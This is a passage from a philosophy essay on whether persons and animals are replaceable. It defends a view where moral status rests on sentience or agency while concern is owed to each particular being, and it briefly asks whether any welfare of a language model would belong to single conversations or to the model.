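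One could object that their guilt comes from breaking a commitment to Ada rather than from treating her as replaceable. Parents take on a duty to bring up their own child that strangers don't have. But if a hospital deliberately let a patient die because a healthier baby was about to be born, the patient could complain even if nobody there loved her or shared a history with her.

### Who counts, and whom the concern is for

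Bradford traces the irreplaceable value of objects to their unrepeatable properties, but she doesn't think this fully explains why people are irreplaceable. An object could have lacked these properties, and some objects have much more of this value than others. Persons, by contrast, seem to have immense and equal irreplaceable value simply because they are persons. Philosophers usually base this value on consciousness or rational autonomy. Persons arguably couldn't lack these features, and the features are repeatable, since new people come to have them every day. Bradford concludes that persons have a further kind of irreplaceable value, perhaps a more important one, which she leaves for later work.

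The answers that apply to everyone suggest that a shared feature, such as sentience or agency, could determine who counts morally, while the concern is still for each particular being. If a man borrows £100 from each of two friends, he owes them the same amount for the same reason, but paying one of them £200 doesn't settle his debt to the other. Claim 3 therefore confuses having an equal claim with being able to take over someone else's claim.

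On this combined view, being a particular person doesn't make a woman matter more than others. An exact duplicate of her would matter just as much, which fits the principle that beings alike in every respect are alike in value. But harming both women would wrong two people, and a kindness to one wouldn't make up for an injury to the other. The view also excludes pennies and rivers, because they have no feelings or goals and so there is nobody to be concerned for.

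A shared history gives friends and families extra reasons to care about people who already matter morally, and it explains why a widow's grief differs from a stranger's regret. But it doesn't determine who matters, so someone who has never had a friend matters as much as anyone else.

The combined view also bears on the claim that if anything about a language model had welfare, it would be a single conversation rather than the model. One model can carry on thousands of conversations at once, usually without any of them affecting the others, so they aren't connected as the parts of a human life are. Each conversation has a unique history, but that alone wouldn't give it moral status. It would also need feelings, or perhaps goals of its own, and it is uncertain whether any conversation has them. If one did, and the welfare belonged to the conversation, starting a new conversation with the same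 model wouldn't make up for losing the old one. If the welfare belonged to the model, the end of a conversation might be only the end of an episode in a longer life. People can also continue a saved conversation in two different ways from the same point, which might make it hard to say which conversation we were concerned about.

### Objections from both sides

People who value particular histories may object that the combined view leaves too much out of a person's identity. Mourners miss a woman's laugh and the way she told a story, whereas the combined view seems to treat her as one more separate holder of a claim. But the mourners' loss is different from the woman's. They have lost someone who shared part of their lives, and she has lost the rest of her own life. If her moral status depended on how rich or distinctive her history was, people with dull lives would have less moral status.

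Utilitarians may object that identity makes no moral difference. If two possible worlds contain equally many people who are equally happy, neither world seems better, whoever those people are. The combined view is compatible with this when we are choosing which people to create. But when someone already exists and would lose her life, the choice is bad for her. Sentientists cannot easily dismiss this harm, since the usual argument for their view starts from the idea that things can go well or badly for a being. If feelings matter because they are good or bad for someone, it seems to matter who that someone is.

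If sentience is enough for moral status, the combined view also implies that a hen is irreplaceable, which Singer and McMahan would probably deny. When a farmer painlessly kills a hen and hatches another, the second hen's life doesn't make up for what the first one lost. That loss may be small, since a hen presumably has much less to lose than a person, and other reasons could more easily outweigh it. Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, points out that better methods of raising and killing animals could easily meet the conditions for replacing them. On the combined view, raising an equally happy flock still isn't enough to justify killing the first. The farmer needs a reason strong enough to outweigh what the first flock loses.

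A harder problem concerns people who don't exist yet. Singer imagines that we keep burning fossil fuels and live slightly better, while people in later centuries have much worse lives than other people would have had under a different energy policy. That policy would have changed where people worked and whom they met, so the people with the worse lives would never have existed. Their lives are still worth living, so we haven't made any of them worse off. If moral concern is always for particular beings, it is hard to say what we have done wrong.

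The best reply is probably to add a second kind of reason, to bring about better lives whoever has them. That would explain why we should change our energy policy and why Parfit's second woman should wait. But this reason could conflict with the claims of people who already exist, and enough good new lives might outweigh one existing person's claim to go on living. The combined view would still imply that no number of new people could make up for that person's loss, but it would need a separate constraint on killing, such as McMahan's, to rule out killing that person for their sake.
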